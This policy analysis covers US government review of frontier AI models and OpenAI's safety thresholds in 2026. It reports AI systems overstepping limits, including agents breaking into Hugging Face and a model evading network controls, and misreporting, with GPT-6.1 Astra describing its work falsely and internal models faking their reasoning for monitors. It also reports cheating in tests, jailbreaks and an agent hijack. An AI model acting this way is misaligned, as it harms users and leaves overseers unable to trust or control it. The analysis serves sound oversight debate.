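OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. It said it was limiting the launch at first to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had "shared with the government" their participation.

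Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter. He began a post on X with "Bad news", said that the limited preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", and promised to work with the government towards general availability as fast as possible. Companies often stagger launches for their own reasons, so his post is important evidence that OpenAI would not have chosen to limit this one.

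It is less clear who chose the customers. OpenAI's wording suggests that it drew up the list and passed it on. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the recipients as entities vetted by the federal government, and OpenAI as acting under pressure. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote the same day that access appeared to be limited to US companies. If he was right, foreign customers again had to wait longer, though this time they did not lose access to anything they were already using.

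On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

Officials have not said what they learned in between. Anthropic, by contrast, described the new filter it built before Fable 5 came back, so outsiders could debate whether it was worthwhile. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The wait may have given government testers time to finish their work. It can't have helped defenders much, because the first six weeks of Glasswing had produced few fixes to open-source software, and OpenAI's partners had less than two weeks.

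### A framework that few people may read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by its deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials briefed a few invited companies and told them the framework would stay private. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies entitled to the details.

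Accounts differ on how much influence those companies had. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the briefing that the companies had not yet seen details. Both reports could be true if the draft was vague.

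According to tportal, an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials gave no reason for the secrecy when Semafor asked, though they had told the companies that they were planning a public event to promote the framework.

On 8 September Semafor reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked the White House to publish the review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around a month of review, while a start-up that hasn't may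 only discover that its model is covered after training it. Few small companies build models near the frontier, so most would probably never need the rules, but they can't be sure without knowing the threshold. Leaving out open-weight developers seems especially odd, since a review is only useful before the weights are released.

People outside government have seen little of the framework's text. The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a records request and a lawsuit, and by 15 September the government had sent it 132 pages. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown: which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign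 governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's AISI, which had already lost access to Fable 5 in June.

Congress may do better than the lawsuit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. From January they will chair the committees that can issue subpoenas, though some incoming chairs are already resisting a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for themselves. Officials met AI companies on 3 December, but the deadlines they announced were for a separate voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

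There is a reasonable case for keeping the details of the framework's tests secret. If developers know the exact hacking tasks in a test, they can train a model to fail them and stay under the threshold. A detailed list of abilities that worry the NSA would also give foreign intelligence services a good idea of which attacks American networks can't withstand. The case for keeping the review procedure secret is weaker, because it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how many days a review can last or which official hears a complaint.

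De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has experience publishing thresholds while keeping its assessment methods classified. It has done this for decades with its export rules, which state the encryption key length or processor performance at which a company needs a licence.

### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the only part of the government that told the public how capable frontier models were. In June, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI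 argued for preserving the centre's power. Companies rarely lobby for their own inspector, but OpenAI may have preferred a civilian agency it knew to the NSA.

The halt has continued past the drafting of the framework. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research. It also had no permanent leader, so the head of its parent institute was filling in. The White House had forced out one director days after he started in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, which the AP puts at about an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI.

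Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will weaken findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

CAISI could use more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6, and that nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The public can't tell whether CAISI found any that OpenAI didn't list.

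A government tester needs to be independent of both the companies it tests and the officials who use its results. If the White House wants to approve a model for commercial reasons, or to punish a company it dislikes, staff who report to the White House will find it hard to report an inconvenient result. Publication used to offer some protection, because everyone could see when officials had ignored the evidence. I would worry less about a centre that reported to the White House if it still published everything, because even an honest finding can't restrain anyone if it isn't published.

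Even a well-run centre would find the work hard. Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework for open models, told the AP that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article and the list of open questions in October, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. In his view, no single step created this system. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Fable 5 order showed what could happen to a company that displeased the administration, and OpenAI then agreed to a delay it didn't want.

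Part of this is inference, because OpenAI has not said that it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, and it may have wanted the government's goodwill for other reasons. But a government letter had just shut down its main rival's best product, so OpenAI had reason to fear the same even without an explicit threat. By 8 July reporters were describing the launch as something the government had permitted, as it would be under a licensing system.

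Conner worries more about what a president could do with such a power in secret. He imagines the administration giving an advanced model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic one, or holding up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that nobody outside would find out, and that published criteria would make both much harder to get away with. Conner's think tank is close to the Democrats, but he accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate.

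The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes the idea of an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, but thinks the current arrangement is worse. An agency that Congress sets up has to tie its decisions to specific risks, explain them publicly and let companies appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private instead, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

Cato's comparison leaves out how long each process takes. OpenAI waited thirteen days, while the FDA usually takes most of a year to review a new drug. A developer might well prefer an arbitrary two-week review to a predictable ten-month one, particularly if its lead over Chinese rivals is short. Cato's ranking is more convincing for customers, competitors and foreigners, who can usually object during a formal procedure but not during a phone call between a company and the White House.

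Cato also claims that the Fable 5 episode shows companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. I don't think it quite shows that, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch and reportedly had its approval. The episode does show that taking part gives a company no protection, which may be more discouraging. The review is worth less to a company if officials can approve its model and then shut it down days later.

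When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would amount to compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the limited launch, he wrote that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him correct. He also favours some oversight, so someone who shares his views can think officials were right to examine GPT-5.6 before its public release but wrong to do so without a standard that OpenAI could try to meet.

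### How GPT-5.6 fares on five tests

De Mooy, a policy consultant, grants that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Her proposals for making such a review fair include published criteria for triggering it, a fixed time limit, a default outcome if time runs out, written reasons and a right of appeal.

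**Published triggers.** A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. OpenAI could not have predicted this for GPT-5.6 from any public document. Officials were still working on the classified threshold in June, and nobody has said which of the model's abilities concerned them.

The obvious public trigger is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows in advance. An earlier federal rule used 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's law uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would use such a number only to decide which models deserve a closer look, because developers can train just below it or improve a model afterwards with little extra computing. Better training methods also make a fixed number less useful. If they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today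 will take fewer than 10²⁶ in about three and a half years, which would put it below the earlier federal threshold. So officials would also need to test what models can do, and revise the number regularly.

The wait was short, at thirteen days, but nobody had promised that it would be. On 26 June, Altman could not tell customers when the preview would end. The order's 30-day period wouldn't have helped him, because it applies before trusted partners get a model, and OpenAI's partners already had it. A useful fixed time limit would run from the start of the review to the public launch, with stated grounds for any extension.

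De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The GPT-5.6 review had no deadline and therefore no such default, and in practice OpenAI waited for approval. The default matters because officials are busy and nobody blames them for a launch that didn't happen. If a release needs their approval, they can block it by doing nothing.

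The danger is that an underfunded testing centre will run out of time on exactly the model that needed more of it. How bad that would be depends on the form of release. Take the assumption from the Fable 5 case, that a dangerous model does harm H each day and that keeping a harmless one back costs C each day, with H equal to 50C. Suppose that another 30 days of testing would certainly settle the matter, and that officials could spot a dangerous hosted model and have it switched off after five days. Releasing it on time is then better if

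p × 5H < (1 − p) × 30C,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. This works out at p below about 11%. If the developer publishes the weights instead and the harm goes on for a year, the 5 becomes 365 and p has to be below about 0.16%. The inputs are invented, but the gap between the two answers is so wide that a single default for every kind of release looks like a mistake. De Mooy's rule suits a hosted model such as GPT-5.6. For open weights, I would let officials ask a judge for a short extension before the deadline.

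Under De Mooy's scheme, a review can end in five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would have to justify the result in writing against published standards. GPT-5.6 in effect got limited deployment and then release, with no public explanation of either. OpenAI may have heard the reasons privately, but other developers could also have used them to learn what to fix before their own launches.

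**Appeal.** De Mooy would let a developer appeal a decision to another government authority. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. It could refuse the request and launch anyway, or it could wait. Even a right of appeal would have been of limited use here, because few appeals finish within thirteen days. For short delays, the deadline and the default protect a developer better. An appeal would matter far more if officials wanted to hold back a model for months.

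De Mooy also worries about who gets early access. By her count, roughly 100 organisations had been approved to use restricted models in August, with no published criteria. She doubts that researchers, small firms or civil society groups will ever have the standing to negotiate access. She wants yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were.

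GPT-5.6 arrived five weeks before the officials' framework was due, so the case shows how they improvised and may tell us little about the finished rules. They may have fixed all of these problems by August. If so, they haven't received credit for it because they kept the framework secret.

### Could the government require approval by law?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and as the *Progressive* case showed, courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. A compulsory review of AI models could conflict with the amendment only if releasing a model counts as speech, and no Supreme Court decision settles whether it does.

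The nearest cases are about computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that making its author get an export licence was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it.

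Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. Programmers read one another's code to learn how it works, but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers. A defender of open models can reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that a model reflects its developer's choices about what it should and shouldn't say. I expect a court would follow something like *Corley* and allow a rule that targeted hacking ability and went no further than necessary. A rule that held models back for their political opinions would almost certainly fail. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell which kind of rule officials are applying.

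A hosted model resembles other services that governments routinely regulate, but its output is largely text, and people use it to write articles, speeches and novels that the First Amendment plainly protects. Withholding the whole model to prevent a few dangerous answers also delays a great many harmless ones. The government's best reply is that users can still write whatever they like with an earlier model, and that a working exploit is a tool for breaking into computers even though it is text.

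Even where speech is involved, courts have sometimes let governments require approval in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required a board to approve every film before cinemas could show it. But the Court said that under a lawful version, the censor would have to decide within a short, fixed period, then either approve the film or go to court and prove its case, with a prompt ruling from the judge. These requirements are very close to De Mooy's time limit, default and appeal. If releasing a model counts as speech, some of her tests may be constitutional requirements.

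A court may still be able to rule against a review that the government calls voluntary. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors naming titles it found objectionable, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but a distributor stopped selling the ones it named, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship. OpenAI's position in June was similar in some ways, but the main difference is that the commission put its threat in writing, while the threat to OpenAI, if there was one, was implied by what had just happened to Anthropic.

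Someone would still have to bring the case. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, discussing a different White House policy on AI, explains that people who sue over government pressure on online speech must show a clear causal link between the pressure and its effect, and a substantial risk that it will harm them again. OpenAI's customers could easily have shown the link, since Altman had announced it publicly, but after 9 July they would have found it much harder to prove the risk of future harm.

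A compulsory system would also need an act of Congress. De Mooy notes that the government can't force companies to hand over their models under the order unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Courts have also become reluctant to read sweeping powers over the economy into old or vague statutes. Congress would therefore have to state clearly that developers must submit certain models, define those models, choose the agency that reviews them and set the penalties for releasing one without approval. It would be wise to include the deadline and the quick route to a judge so that the law could survive a First Amendment challenge. Conner wants the law to allow only temporary restrictions, require disclosure and perhaps let Congress override the restrictions.

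Just Security predicts courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorizes. But a court can block it only if someone sues, and a company that expects permission within two weeks has very little reason to sue.

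## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, August to December 2026: a company applies its own safety thresholds

OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back at the government's request, but it applied its own safety rules to two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in those rules, and two days later it released the model. It could do so because the danger levels determine which safeguards a model needs, and no level rules out a release. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra sound milder, but OpenAI cancelled its release at the end of the month because the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its own work.

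### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm and sets two levels for each. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger.

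| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
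| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for deeper tests, such as attempts by human experts. The committee uses both the test results and "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached a level. If it finds that the model has, it assesses whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can then recommend releasing the model, releasing it on other terms, or strengthening the safeguards. The framework sets no numerical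 limit on the risk that may remain.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model. He can reject the advisory committee's advice or decide without it. The company's leadership appoints the advisory committee's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees release decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage before any customer uses it. If a model's hacking ability is rated Critical, OpenAI's rules require the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can then resume development, and release the model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

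OpenAI had no such standard when it published this version of the framework in April 2025, though it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. A commentary on the new version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and concluded that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

### From "cannot rule out" to release

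On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, and set up monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent.

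Training had already slowed because agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes securing the company's research systems as costly and a cause of long delays.

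OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on 1 September and set out the evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and discovered and used two zero-days while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer when a browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-defended operating system.

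The definition of Critical requires such exploits in "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI described successes against only a few. OpenAI could probably have argued for High on the published evidence, so its choice of Critical seems cautious.

In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. It had trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests, added filters and monitors that can stop unauthorised activity, and reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue would get those functions later. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

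This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would get at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be above 99%. This calculation doesn't estimate the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and an attacker would also have to get past the filters and avoid losing the account. But it means the case for releasing Astra depends heavily on the other layers of protection. OpenAI left most details of those layers for a document it would publish at launch.

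OpenAI also tested whether Astra would do what the agents had done to Hugging Face. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems, so that the model could cheat by attacking those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This doesn't prove that Astra would never cheat. If there were 100 tests, for example, a model that cheats up to about 3% of the time would still have a reasonable chance of not cheating in any of them. A model may also behave better in a test than in real use, a problem that OpenAI's framework lists as needing more research.

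### Did the threshold bind?

A rule binds a company if it makes the company do something it would otherwise have avoided. After 7 August, OpenAI halted some work on Astra, extended its monitoring and restricted functions that customers would probably have paid for. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. These measures were a real burden, but the break-in at Hugging Face explains some of them. OpenAI might have tightened its security that summer even if Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor.

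The instruction to halt development had less effect. OpenAI kept training and testing Astra on a smaller scale, under stricter controls, while it decided whether the model was Critical. It could reply that the instruction applies only after a formal finding, or that it had already specified adequate safeguards. Either reading is possible, and OpenAI decides which one to use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company was still rewriting the framework, which it had expected to update before reaching this point. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical.

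Outsiders had little chance to object. They had known since 7 August that a Critical finding was possible, but OpenAI announced the finding and its approval of the safeguards together, two days before the launch.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October as the model behind ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to the Journal's account in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

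Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. She described a trade-off in which making a model less likely to give up at obstacles makes it more useful, but can also lead it to get around obstacles it should respect.

None of these faults is a High or Critical capability, but the framework treats lying to users as evidence that a model can't be trusted to follow instructions. This matters when OpenAI relies on the model following instructions as a safeguard. The framework may therefore have influenced the decision, but Jain did not say which rule sets the standard or how far the model fell short of it.

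Pearl concludes that GPT-6.1 Astra was a faulty product and gives OpenAI credit for not shipping it. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back, since few people want to pay for an assistant that lies about its work, and it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It was also under pressure over its security. On 20 September, a model in training had bypassed network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

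Still, it must have been hard for OpenAI to cancel a major launch at short notice, just before its developer conference. The cancellation is decent evidence that bad safety results can stop a release at the company. It is much weaker evidence that the published thresholds can, because OpenAI's stated reasons were unrelated to them.

### Who at OpenAI can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every AI laboratory three questions. Who inside it can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They think a proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation.

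Under OpenAI's framework, Altman can refuse a release and the board can overrule him. But he may delegate the decision, so the framework doesn't identify who approved Astra. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a good system to a rocket launch, where each controller reports in turn and any one can hold the countdown. OpenAI chose the opposite arrangement, since under its framework the Safety Advisory Group can't "filibuster".

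OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI writes that the advisory group "may" review its determinations. This sounds looser than the 2025 framework, which has the group assess every covered launch, though OpenAI may not have intended a change.

OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, and Jain took over provisionally. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say earlier in development. That is plausible, but the arrangement also makes one executive responsible both for research and for the people who may need to interrupt it. Glaese did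 put safety first in August, when, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she told researchers, in effect, that their work would wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

People who say no also need to know that they will keep their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production without being punished. OpenAI lets every employee report suspected breaches of its framework and promises to investigate. But before its outside assessors started work in November, it fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's ostensible reason was inappropriate information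 sharing during outside safety work, and worries that the firings will make others more cautious. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but employees will probably still consider what happened to Korbak when deciding whether to speak to an outside assessor.

OpenAI has a better answer on the ability to stop, which it used repeatedly between July and September. It has since built what it calls a Control Room, which ITHome reports can cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still want an independent observer to watch a test.

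### Outside checks, and how fast they work

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the voluntary agreements under which American and British government testers work with the company. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI, and could then take over the agent's session about half of the time. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which some press reports confused with GPT-6.1 Astra. But neither body can delay a launch. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to reconsider the Astra release, though a single senator can't compel a company to act.

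A state can go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A judge may eventually restrict or penalise the company, but could hardly do so in the two days between Astra's designation and its release.

OpenAI's main answer to the risk of AI building AI too fast to check is its Critical level for self-improvement. A model would reach that level if it cut the time for a generation of progress to, for example, four weeks and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold is a usable number, but it measures only how fast the company builds models. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long they take to check them as well. For Astra,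 OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a finding.

Outside investigators already struggle to review all the evidence themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. There was so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If people can't check that work either, they may keep formally approving each launch without really knowing what they have approved.

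### Writing, applying and amending the same rule

OpenAI knew what Astra could do before anyone else because it had the model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, and the training records. It went from test results to a public warning within days, while a government agency would first have needed to learn that the model existed. A company can also revise its rules as fast as the technology changes, whereas a legislature in 2023 would have had trouble writing a sensible law about agents that escape their test environments.

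OpenAI writes the rule, decides whether a model falls under it, judges the safeguards and can amend the rule afterwards. Until 2025 its framework also had danger levels for persuasion. A model was rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI then removed the category, arguing that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has a part to play but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI may have been right to concentrate on other dangers, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

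Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause is based on marginal risk, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer and lets OpenAI judge how much risk the change would add.

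Freezing these rules would be foolish, because early versions are bound to contain mistakes. A fairer arrangement would let a company tighten its rules at any time, but require it to judge each model by rules at least as strict as those in force when it began testing that model. The company then couldn't loosen a threshold to fit a model it already wanted to sell.

Outsiders can judge a company's safety rules as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governments are also attaching legal duties to these frameworks, and OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. However, checking whether a company follows its rules requires someone independent with access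 to its internal workings.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of assessments.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
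| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but has a narrower scope than it proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

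The assessors get much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of them seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

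OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

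thezvi welcomes the assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator with that job could have asked what the Safety Advisory Group recommended for Astra, and whether OpenAI halted everything its framework required it to halt. The nearest thing is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would include information about how test results influence release decisions.

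Even an evaluator with complete access could only inspect the model and report. Rosenbacke and colleagues see such access as a first step, after which a contract could give an outsider the power to stop a release. The outsider might block a safe model by mistake, but the contract could limit a stop to a few weeks unless further tests confirmed the danger. For a hosted model like Astra, an independent check would be worth that short delay.

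### The White House accord

OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and leading AI companies. CNA (2026) reported that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December, the companies are each to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

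The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to tell what difference the auditor will make. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer an agreeable one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can refuse to approve a company's accounts, which alarms investors and attracts regulators. The milestones announced in December attach no such consequence to an AI auditor's objection. A company could meet all of them and still release a model despite a damning audit report.

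## Models kept inside the company, autumn 2026: whether never releasing is a legitimate answer

A developer that cancels a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, can keep using the model itself. By November 2026 some people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies should stop releasing frontier models altogether. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would also mean that only the companies' own staff could use the most capable AI in the world.

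### What the employees said

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their newest internal models were safe to release. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate, who said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders expected a technical fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

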